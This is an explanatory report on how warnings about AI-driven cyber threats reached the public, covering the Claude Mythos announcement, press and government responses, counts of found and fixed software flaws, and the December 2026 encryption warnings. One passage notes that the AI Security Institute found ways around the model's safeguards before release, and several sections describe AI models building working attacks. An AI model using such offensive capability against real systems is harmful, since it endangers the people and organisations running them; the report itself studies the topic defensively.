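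Research on health news suggests that news stories often repeat exaggerations in press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. About 40% of the press releases gave stronger advice than the journal article did. When a press release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get news coverage.

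Those comparisons cannot prove that press releases cause the exaggeration, since some topics may lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases, changing some to match the evidence more closely or to state its limits. Many press offices did not use their assigned wording, which weakened the test. News stories tended to follow the wording that the press offices released, and the more careful press releases got as much coverage as the others.

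If technology news works in the same way, Anthropic had a good deal of control over what people read, and it could have put the advice about updates in its main announcement without losing publicity. University press officers exaggerate advice because health stories are usually about what readers should eat or do, but a story about an AI system that breaks into computers is newsworthy without any advice.

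### The bank meeting and the official letters

On the day of the announcement, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure they knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported the meeting later that week, citing people familiar with the matter. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned, many of whom were already in town for another meeting.

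Bloomberg's story does not describe the precautions or include advice for the banks' customers. It does give the warning more authority, because the public had mostly had only Anthropic's word for the danger, and now two of the most powerful financial officials in the country seemed to believe it. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

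Hassett also gave a different reason from Anthropic's for withholding the model. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back until "our officials have figured everything out". In its documents, Anthropic describes the decision as its own and says general release depends on better safeguards. It mentions discussions with the government but no such agreement.

Anthropic had been briefing American officials before 7 April, so the meeting probably resulted from private warnings and might have taken place without a public announcement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that the meeting "was undoubtedly a reflection" of those discussions. That is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't justify "undoubtedly".

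The British government gave people more advice on what to do. A week after the announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent an open letter to businesses. Quinn reports in *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs* that they told firms to adopt official security guidance and use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre. According to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, they also asked executives to take direct responsibility for security and prepare to recover from an attack. Much of this advice repeated older guidance, including installing updates, monitoring networks and planning how to respond to an incident.

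The two headlines added the words "superhacker" and "panic", but both articles included the ministers' advice. This was easy to do because the letter's main purpose was to give advice.

British officials also had evidence from outside Anthropic, because the government's AI Security Institute had tested the model itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, in a field where models were already improving rapidly. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack in full.

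The Record's article also reports the test's limits, which a single quotation from a minister does not. The simulated networks had no security staff and no monitoring, and an attacker ran no risk of being caught. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, and that its performance against well-defended ones was hard to judge. That warning is more useful to a small business with neglected software than a general statement about every operating system, because it identifies who is at risk and implies what to do about it.

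Regulators elsewhere sent similar messages. MDDI, Singapore's ministry for digital development, told parliament that the financial regulator had gathered the heads of major financial institutions and that the cybersecurity agency would write to company boards. The ministry argued that the problem was the general direction of the technology rather than any single model. That argument is less newsworthy, but it gives boards less reason to stop worrying once news coverage fades.

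### Security vendors and social media

Security vendors used the announcement to find customers. CrowdStrike, one of the launch partners, advertised a white paper with the words "Mythos is just the beginning". CrowdStrike's *Five Steps for Frontier AI Security Readiness* (2026) says that AI is shrinking the time defenders have before an attack "to minutes". For comparison, the model took about half a day to build one of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail, and just under a day to build the other. CrowdStrike may have had other evidence for its figure, but the advertisement gives none.

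Its five steps include focusing on the flaws that attackers can exploit, which is sensible, and responding "at machine speed", which most readers could not do without buying something. The marketing still contained advice, but some of it had become a reason to buy.

Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an article from another vendor, says that Anthropic published the system card, then immediately decided to withhold the model and "triggered an emergency meeting" with the banks. Anthropic had actually made its decision before it published anything, and the officials met the bankers on the day of publication. The article's order of events makes it look as though the published evidence had alarmed the government.

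Organisations that serve security professionals did better. On 8 April, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* the arrival of the "Vulnpocalypse", a word his colleagues had been using for months for a time when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. But the Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* repeats, almost word for word, Anthropic's advice to install updates faster, automate the process, treat security fixes as urgent and search one's own code with existing models. Koetzle, in *From the RSAC Global CISO Community*, collected practical suggestions from discussions among heads of security.

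So people who already worked in security were the most likely to get the instructions. The general public seems to have heard about the threat without them, although a handful of articles is too few to show how the press as a whole covered it.

Discussion on social media soon turned to Anthropic itself. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and author Newport cites a video by the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's announcements to the yearly launch of a slightly improved iPhone, "except here the product is existential dread". Newport urges readers to discount almost entirely what AI companies claim about their own products. A viewer who does so feels less fear but also misses the advice about updates, which would be sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated everything.

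### Warning or advertisement?

Critics had good reasons to see the announcement as publicity. It advertised the model's capabilities and gave the price participants would pay once their credits ran out, which was $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Limited access can also make a product seem more important and its maker more responsible, according to PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*. One reader of security expert Bruce Schneier's blog found the timing suspiciously close to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

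Germain's BBC article contrasts AI companies with McDonald's, which, he writes, does not announce that it has made a burger so delicious that selling it would be unethical. In TechFeed's summary, the philosopher Shannon Vallor links talk of almost supernaturally dangerous technology to a feeling of powerlessness. This is close to the fatalism that Witte's model predicts, though Vallor was giving her judgement and had not measured anyone's reaction.

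Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or given any false-positive rates (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Safety First Puts Anthropic Ahead in Game of AI Spin*). A false positive is a reported flaw that turns out not to be real. People have to check each report, so a tool that reports 10,000 flaws is much less useful if only 900 are real than if 9,000 are. Khlaaf also argued that keeping the model private let Anthropic appear responsible while preventing experts from testing the company's claims.

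Anthropic partly answered her in its documents. Carlini and colleagues reported no false positives so far in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, where software can automatically check whether a crash is genuine. In the main announcement, Anthropic wrote that testing tools had run one faulty line of FFmpeg's code five million times without noticing the problem. But one example doesn't systematically compare the model with those tools, and the reviewers' agreement about severity doesn't provide a false-positive rate. The AI Security Institute's test gave outsiders some independent evidence, but it measured how well the model could attack simulated networks and could not show whether the thousands of flaws were real.

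People who took the warning seriously discussed how defenders could use the extra time. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, compared the period before wider release to football's transfer window, when clubs can strengthen their teams. He thought the institute's results brought realism to a "frenzy" but still showed that hacking abilities were improving faster than people had thought. AI Now's excerpt also quotes a commentator named Ajder, who said the claims "appear to be substantial" and did not see the announcement as theatre.

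How much time the announcement gave people to protect themselves depends on how far ahead of other models Mythos was. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that many news outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could already have used those models, and withholding Mythos would have protected few people.

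Anthropic partly agreed with him about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they saw a much bigger difference between it and Mythos in turning flaws into working attacks. But Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was better at finding flaws too. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase isn't necessarily all due to the model.

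A company can give a true warning partly because it is good for business, as makers of smoke alarms do. The warning is useful, and not just publicity, if the flaws were real and someone fixed them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published a false-positive rate on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), though it did not present the figure as a reply to Khlaaf. Anthropic had used Mythos to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in severity.

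| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |
| Fixed, with a public advisory | 65 |

The rows do not form a perfect sequence, because the 530 include unchecked reports that some maintainers requested. But the top half covers much of what Khlaaf asked about. About 9% of the checked reports were false positives, and another 28% described real flaws but overstated their severity. Anthropic still offered no systematic comparison with older tools.

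Only 75 of the 530 reported flaws, or 14%, had a fix. Anthropic said this was because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw.

The launch partners could move faster because they were repairing their own products. Together they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

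*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews Anthropic's public record of reported flaws nearly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. By then Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 findings across all severities. Only 2,736 of them appeared in the record, which listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates.

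Garrity noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn or merged more reports than maintainers had fixed, and he doubts its claim that 91.4% of the findings were genuine. His figures are not enough to show whether the claim is true. Withdrawn and duplicate reports make up 9% of all recorded reports, which would fit Anthropic's claim almost exactly, but 55% of the 449 reports with a final outcome. The outcomes of the remaining reports are not yet known, and Anthropic may have withdrawn some reports for reasons other than error.

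He found better evidence that the model overstated severity. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may be reluctant to call their own software dangerous, but the outside firms had also lowered many of the model's ratings in May.

Anthropic's totals were also inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 flaws fixed and 462 official advisories, more than twice the number of fixes in its detailed record. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping and still considers AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws. But a company that claims "thousands" of flaws in its headline should be able to give a consistent count of those it has helped fix, so that people can judge whether to trust the next announcement.

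In these counts, "fixed" means only that a maintainer has repaired the code. Neither Anthropic nor Garrity reports how many users have installed the new versions. The maintainers were also responding to private reports about their own software, which Anthropic could have sent without a public announcement.

### What other organisations did

Organisations outside the project had only the public warning to guide them. Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026) quotes a business leader, Wikramanayake, whose company did not have access to the model. She said that firms like hers were "having to figure out where we may have vulnerabilities" and fix them. These firms were acting on the warning, but without the model, which Anthropic's partners could use to search their own systems. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations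 on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic says the project led many organisations to check their own code with models already on sale. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for doing this, customers used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This figure is the closest available to a count of protective actions outside the project. But some customers would presumably have tried a new tool even without the warning.

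Most of what is known about banks' responses concerns meetings. Officials in Washington, Ottawa, London and Singapore gathered financial executives to discuss the risk, and Singapore's ministry says its institutions have been strengthening their defences. The security vendor Upwind describes a more concrete response. It says a large North American bank is spending six months fixing minor flaws it had previously decided to tolerate, because the bank concluded that attackers could now exploit such flaws before its next quarterly review. Upwind does not name the bank and has products to sell, and this one example of a serious response doesn't show how common such responses are.

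Upwind also describes a customer that tried Mythos, decided its own team of testers was still better, and strengthened its defences anyway. People can evidently doubt part of what an AI company says and still take precautions.

### The public release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. According to the website mythos.one, the public version, Claude Fable 5, passed high-risk requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions in some areas, went only to approved organisations. Anthropic says in *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that models of this kind are especially good at working out how to exploit flaws, and that it is therefore widening access carefully.

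Nine weeks is longer than the 43 days that the median organisation in Verizon's report took to install a complete fix. But most of the flaws Mythos had found still had no fix available by June, so the extra time mainly helped the companies searching and repairing their own software. Everyone else depended on the safeguards, whose strength was disputed. In the House of Lords debate published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and said the government had advised companies and regulators about the risks.

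Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the U.S. Commerce Department then placed export controls on both models within days of their release, in effect forcing them offline, without an official explanation. A bipartisan group of lawmakers demanded one. People trying to judge the danger could not easily tell whether the government knew something alarming or was continuing its earlier quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

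By October, Anthropic was widening access again. It offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work, to models including the newer Mythos 5.1.

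## The encryption warnings of December 2026

The flaws Mythos found were in particular programs, whose maintainers could fix them one at a time. In late November, rumours spread that AI had found a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. Such a weakness is worse because software makers can't repair it. Organisations have to replace the affected method everywhere they use it, which can take years, and they have to believe that the replacement is better.

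Between 30 November and 5 December, AI companies and the American government issued five main messages about encryption. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the messages seemed mixed, so even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was.

### What encryption protects and what is replacing it

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* gives bank logins, private chats and Wi-Fi networks as everyday examples. Most computers have long relied on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography to agree on a key and check each other's identity. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) explains that RSA depends on how hard it is to find the two secret primes that were multiplied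 to make a huge number. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem, but a large quantum computer could solve both quickly. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once someone does.

NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved post-quantum methods. The two relevant here are ML-KEM, which computers use to agree on keys, and ML-DSA, which they use to make digital signatures that prove a message or update is genuine. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions.

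The switch had begun well before December. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network already uses ML-KEM. Few users can have chosen it, since browsers and websites make the change for them. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October NIST set federal milestones of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, and said it would disallow quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035. Any effect of the December warnings has to be measured as a change from those plans.

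### From the first rumours to the joint statement

America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) traces the speculation to October. The speculation grew on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. He had not seen the work. On 27 November he added that the breakthrough he knew about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems", but people were already claiming online that AI had broken RSA.

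On 29 November, 21 cryptographers announced that they had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on discoveries of this kind. That weekend an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement the group had not yet published, and Elon Musk said he had heard the RSA rumour "from a few people". On the morning of 30 November, the German cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a common version. Tangermann (2026) reports the agency's statement accurately in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, but the headline says the agency warned that RSA "may have been cracked", which makes a review of a rumour look like evidence for it.

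Late that day, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One described a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, found by an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic called the attack theoretical. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government on 16 November, so the review group could publish an assessment on the day the papers came out.

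On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and vendors of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance.

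On 3 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. In a short statement late that afternoon, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They added that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

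Aaronson had therefore been right that both companies had found something. The popular version of the rumour, that AI could already break RSA, remained unconfirmed. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the whole story for lack of published proof, or to empty a bank account because of it.

### What each message offered its audience

The messages differed in how bad they made the danger sound, whom they placed at risk and what they told people about the remedy.

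| Message | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours, to 30 November | Extreme: common encryption already broken | Everyone | No remedy | Nobody, without knowing what to replace |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | Low now, uncertain later | Users of the new standards, in theory | Slightly lower for ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Cryptographers and standards bodies |
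| NSA's call, 2 December | High: a "significant threat" | Sensitive government networks, and by implication others | High: move to the post-quantum standards | Operators of those networks and their suppliers |
| Three agencies, 2 December | Moderate: not "immediate and widespread" | Users of "some cryptography", unnamed | A call for upgrades | Technology and infrastructure companies |
| Eight companies, 2 December | No description | No description | Support for the standards, without reasons | Organisations in general |
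| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Real weaknesses, but no immediate threat | Users of unnamed methods | High, with a reason: the new standards use different mathematics | Organisations able to replace their encryption |

The two government messages of 2 December can be reconciled, although one used the words "immediately accelerate" and the other described no "immediate" threat. If replacing encryption takes years and attackers may be able to exploit the weakness in a few years, organisations should start now even though the threat is not immediate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who makes the same point clearly by calling the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. But readers who saw both government messages had to work this out for themselves.

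The phrase "immediate and widespread" is also ambiguous. It would fit a danger that is immediate but affects only a few systems, or one that will affect nearly everyone but not yet. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI removed some of the ambiguity by saying that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

*Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) has only two sentences and no alarming words, but eight large technology companies, several of them rivals, published it together late at night. Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*, reports that many observers wondered whether the danger had already arrived. Because the statement was so short, people may have judged the severity from who had signed it and when.

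Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, raised the alarm more openly, writing "Do not ignore this" in a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He said his company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume the problem affected anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Prince and these experts almost entirely agreed on what organisations should do, though they disagreed about how worried people should be.

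### Who was at risk?

Every official message was weakest on susceptibility. For example, a bank's security chief could not learn from any of them whether the bank's own systems depended on a weakened encryption method.

People looked for clues in the NSA's guidance for sensitive networks, which listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not call these methods broken, and none is currently approved for use in those networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

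The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the secret discovery was probably a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it is still too slow for anyone to carry out.

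This is only a guess, though a plausible one from people who know the subject. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has revealed whether the findings crack any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

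Secrecy may still have been the right choice. Naming the weak method would show attackers where to look, and Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. But skilled attackers can read the NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did. By the end of the week, leaving out the names was probably hiding less from them than from managers at ordinary companies, who could not tell a good inference from a bad one.

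How quickly to act also depends on the reader. The NSA was writing mainly for people who run classified and military systems, but a dentist's practice that heard only this warning could reasonably have thought it was already late. In Britain, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users and systems.

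### Did the lattice attack undermine the remedy?

Anthropic's report of 30 November may have worked against the other messages. It described an attack on the mathematics of two post-quantum standards, and two days later officials urged organisations to adopt them quickly. The experiments described earlier suggest that frightening messages work less well on people who doubt the remedy. A manager who had skimmed both stories might have concluded that the new encryption was already failing and that AI would break whatever came next.

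News coverage made this easy to believe. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's disclosures and described the two standards as "central to the government's new encryption suite". That would mean the government had responded to a problem with the new standards by telling people to install them faster. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, also covered the lattice result and the call to migrate in one story. Matishak and Martin were more careful, writing that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research and noting that the NSA had left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance.

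Doubters could also quote Anthropic, which wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind of lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

The attack itself gives much less reason for doubt. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes its scale as "galactic". Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits). Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach.

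An attack can be slower than existing ones and still interest mathematicians, because they care about how the number of steps grows with the size of the code. Suppose the best known attack on a code of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes *n* × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Doubling the size of the code squares the number of steps in the known attack but only doubles the number in the new one, so the new attack is faster for any code larger than about 1,010. At a size of 256, though, the known attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁸. Anthropic's attack gains a similar kind of advantage when one number in the design of these codes grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that number fixed at 256 and gain extra strength in another way.

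The useful comparison for an organisation is between the new standards and the old ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommended continuing the switch to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. Anthropic found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. An organisation that delayed the switch because of the lattice paper would be keeping weaker encryption to avoid a hypothetical fault in the stronger replacement.

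Some doubt about ML-KEM is still reasonable, because the group expects researchers to improve the attack soon and does not know whether the improvements will make it practical. Some equipment that organisations buy now will stay in service for many years. The group therefore advises them to choose the highest security level they can, to combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and to design systems that let them swap one method for another. Browsers typically already pair ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

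Publishing the attack could have raised some people's confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and these two standards had just survived an attempt by an unusually capable AI system. Cryptographers do think this way, but someone who reads only headlines is less likely to find news of an attack reassuring.

Reporters and commentators confused the two discoveries, but nobody has shown that the confusion reduced trust in the new standards. To find out, a researcher would have needed to ask the people who choose encryption for their organisations how much they trusted the standards before 30 November and again after 2 December. A large effect among specialists would be surprising, since they could read the review group's assessment on the first day. Managers who control budgets but do not follow cryptography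 were more likely to misunderstand.

Anthropic knew on 2 December that the two discoveries were unrelated, because it had made both a lattice discovery and one of the secret ones. It left this out of the statement it signed that night and disclosed it three days later. The companies had been consulting the government on what to disclose and when, so the delay may not have been entirely their choice.

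### What organisations committed to

Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years, and would move critical systems sooner. Skinner's *How to Protect Yourself Online After Cloudfare’s Warning Over AI Encryption* reports that Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

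These are the strongest responses of the week, because each changes an earlier plan and the companies' targets have dates that others can check, though they are still promises. The eight-company endorsement is weaker because it has no deadline. Several other dates in the coverage were set before the warnings, so they cannot be responses to them. These include Google's 2029 target and the rule that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January.

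The organisations that changed their dates also knew more than the public did. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses, and Cloudflare had received a briefing. Their decisions show everyone else that people who know the details take the danger seriously, but not that a public warning without details can persuade an organisation to move faster.

Many organisations would find it hard to switch encryption even if they were persuaded to. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company, expects critical infrastructure operators and others without the money or staff to have the most difficulty. His company has services to sell, but the point is plausible. The cryptographer Chenkai Weng told Skinner that there seems to be no mechanism to make companies switch, and that earlier replacements of outdated encryption took years.

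Moving faster is also risky. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the year 2000 upgrades, which organisations had years to plan and test. A hasty replacement could take important systems offline. For example, an organisation rushing to meet a deadline could break its payment system, causing immediate harm while trying to prevent a harm that might never happen.

### Investors and bitcoin owners

Caputo and colleagues report that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while cybersecurity shares soared. Both moves make sense, since cryptocurrencies use some of the methods that the NSA wanted removed, and a large replacement programme would bring security companies more business. But investors were guessing about future prices, and selling a bitcoin only passes the risk of theft to the buyer.

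One set of bitcoin transactions looks more like protection. On 3 December four wallets that had been inactive for nearly 17 years, since bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that this happened hours after the government's warning. If the owners kept the coins, they lowered their exposure without passing it to anyone else. The timing is unlikely to be chance, but nobody knows the owners' reasons, and one person may control all four wallets.

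### Advice to the public

The official messages gave ordinary people almost no advice on how to protect themselves. On 5 December an American official told Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food", which ruled out one precaution without suggesting another.

News outlets supplied the missing advice. Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Skinner that the main thing is to keep software up to date. Her advice suits the danger because browsers and apps deliver new encryption through ordinary updates. Portnoy said that people with an up-to-date browser "shouldn't have anything to worry about", provided their bank had done its job. That condition matters because customers cannot upgrade a bank's systems.

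Ali Dehghantanha, a professor at the University of Guelph, advised people to retire phones and routers that no longer receive updates, because they will never get the new protection. He also expected criminals to exploit the news by calling people about an "urgent security upgrade" or telling them to move their savings somewhere safe. He recommended hanging up and calling the number on the back of the bank card. A warning can help fraudsters even when the danger it describes is distant, and frightened people who have no instructions are presumably easier to fool.

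In *Here's how to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise*, Scribner (2026) puts automatic updates and better protection for e-mail and bank accounts first, followed by old passwords and backups, which readers "can leave for tomorrow". The article shows which menus to open on a phone or computer and says that readers don't have to fix everything at once. Redmiles and colleagues had complained that security advice usually comes without such a ranking.

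The same article says that AI is reaching a point where it "can crack the codes that keep our digital lives private", which goes well beyond what the companies or the government had confirmed. Most of its advice, such as using stronger passwords and making backups, is sensible protection against ordinary criminals, who were already a threat before the warnings, but would do nothing about a weakness in encryption.

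This coverage still served the public better than much of the early coverage of Mythos, which described the threat but left out the advice on updates. Nobody has yet counted how many people turned on automatic updates after reading the December coverage.

### What a few days cannot show

Nobody outside a small group knows which encryption methods the discoveries affect or how soon attackers will be able to use them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the warnings exaggerated or understated the danger, or whether a hospital that waits a year is being careless.

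The effect on behaviour is just as uncertain. Organisations usually need months to list where they use encryption before they can replace any of it, so nobody can tell from inaction in the first week whether they were ignoring the warning, planning, or had given up. Researchers could later scan the internet for new encryption, as Durumeric and colleagues did for repairs after Heartbleed. But ML-KEM was already widely used and organisations already faced government deadlines to switch, so a further rise in its use would not by itself show that the warnings had worked. Changes of plan shortly after 2 December by organisations that had not been privately briefed would be better evidence.

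The companies' own promises will be easier to check. By the middle of 2027, anyone will be able to connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's public servers and see which encryption they offer, but outsiders won't be able to inspect the companies' internal systems.

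## Surveys and interviews on fatalism

Records of updates and password changes show that many people do nothing after a warning, but the records don't show whether those people have decided that acting is pointless. Interviewers have easily found people who feel resigned about computer security, but it is much harder to show that warnings made them feel that way.

### Security fatigue

NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes the best-known interviews. In 2016 Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues published an analysis of 40 interviews from early 2011 with computer users in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania. The interviewers asked about online shopping and banking, security terms, and security icons and tools. They didn't ask about weariness, but more than half of the interviewees brought it up.

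The researchers define *security fatigue* as a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Interviewees expressed resignation, loss of control and fatalism, and one had stopped paying attention to warnings. The researchers say that weary people put off decisions, choose the easiest option or break security rules.

The researchers studied the language people used, and their 40 interviewees do not represent the American population, as CyberScoop points out. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* overstates the study's findings when it concludes that fatigue has made "many of us numb" to online dangers. The interviews show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

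The interviewees had different reasons for not protecting themselves. Some thought they were too unimportant to be attacked, and knew nobody who had been hacked. Some thought security was the job of their bank, an online shop or someone with more experience. Others asked how they could protect their data when large organisations keep suffering breaches. Only this last reason is close to fatalism. People who think nobody would attack them see little danger, and people who leave security to their bank may expect the bank to succeed.

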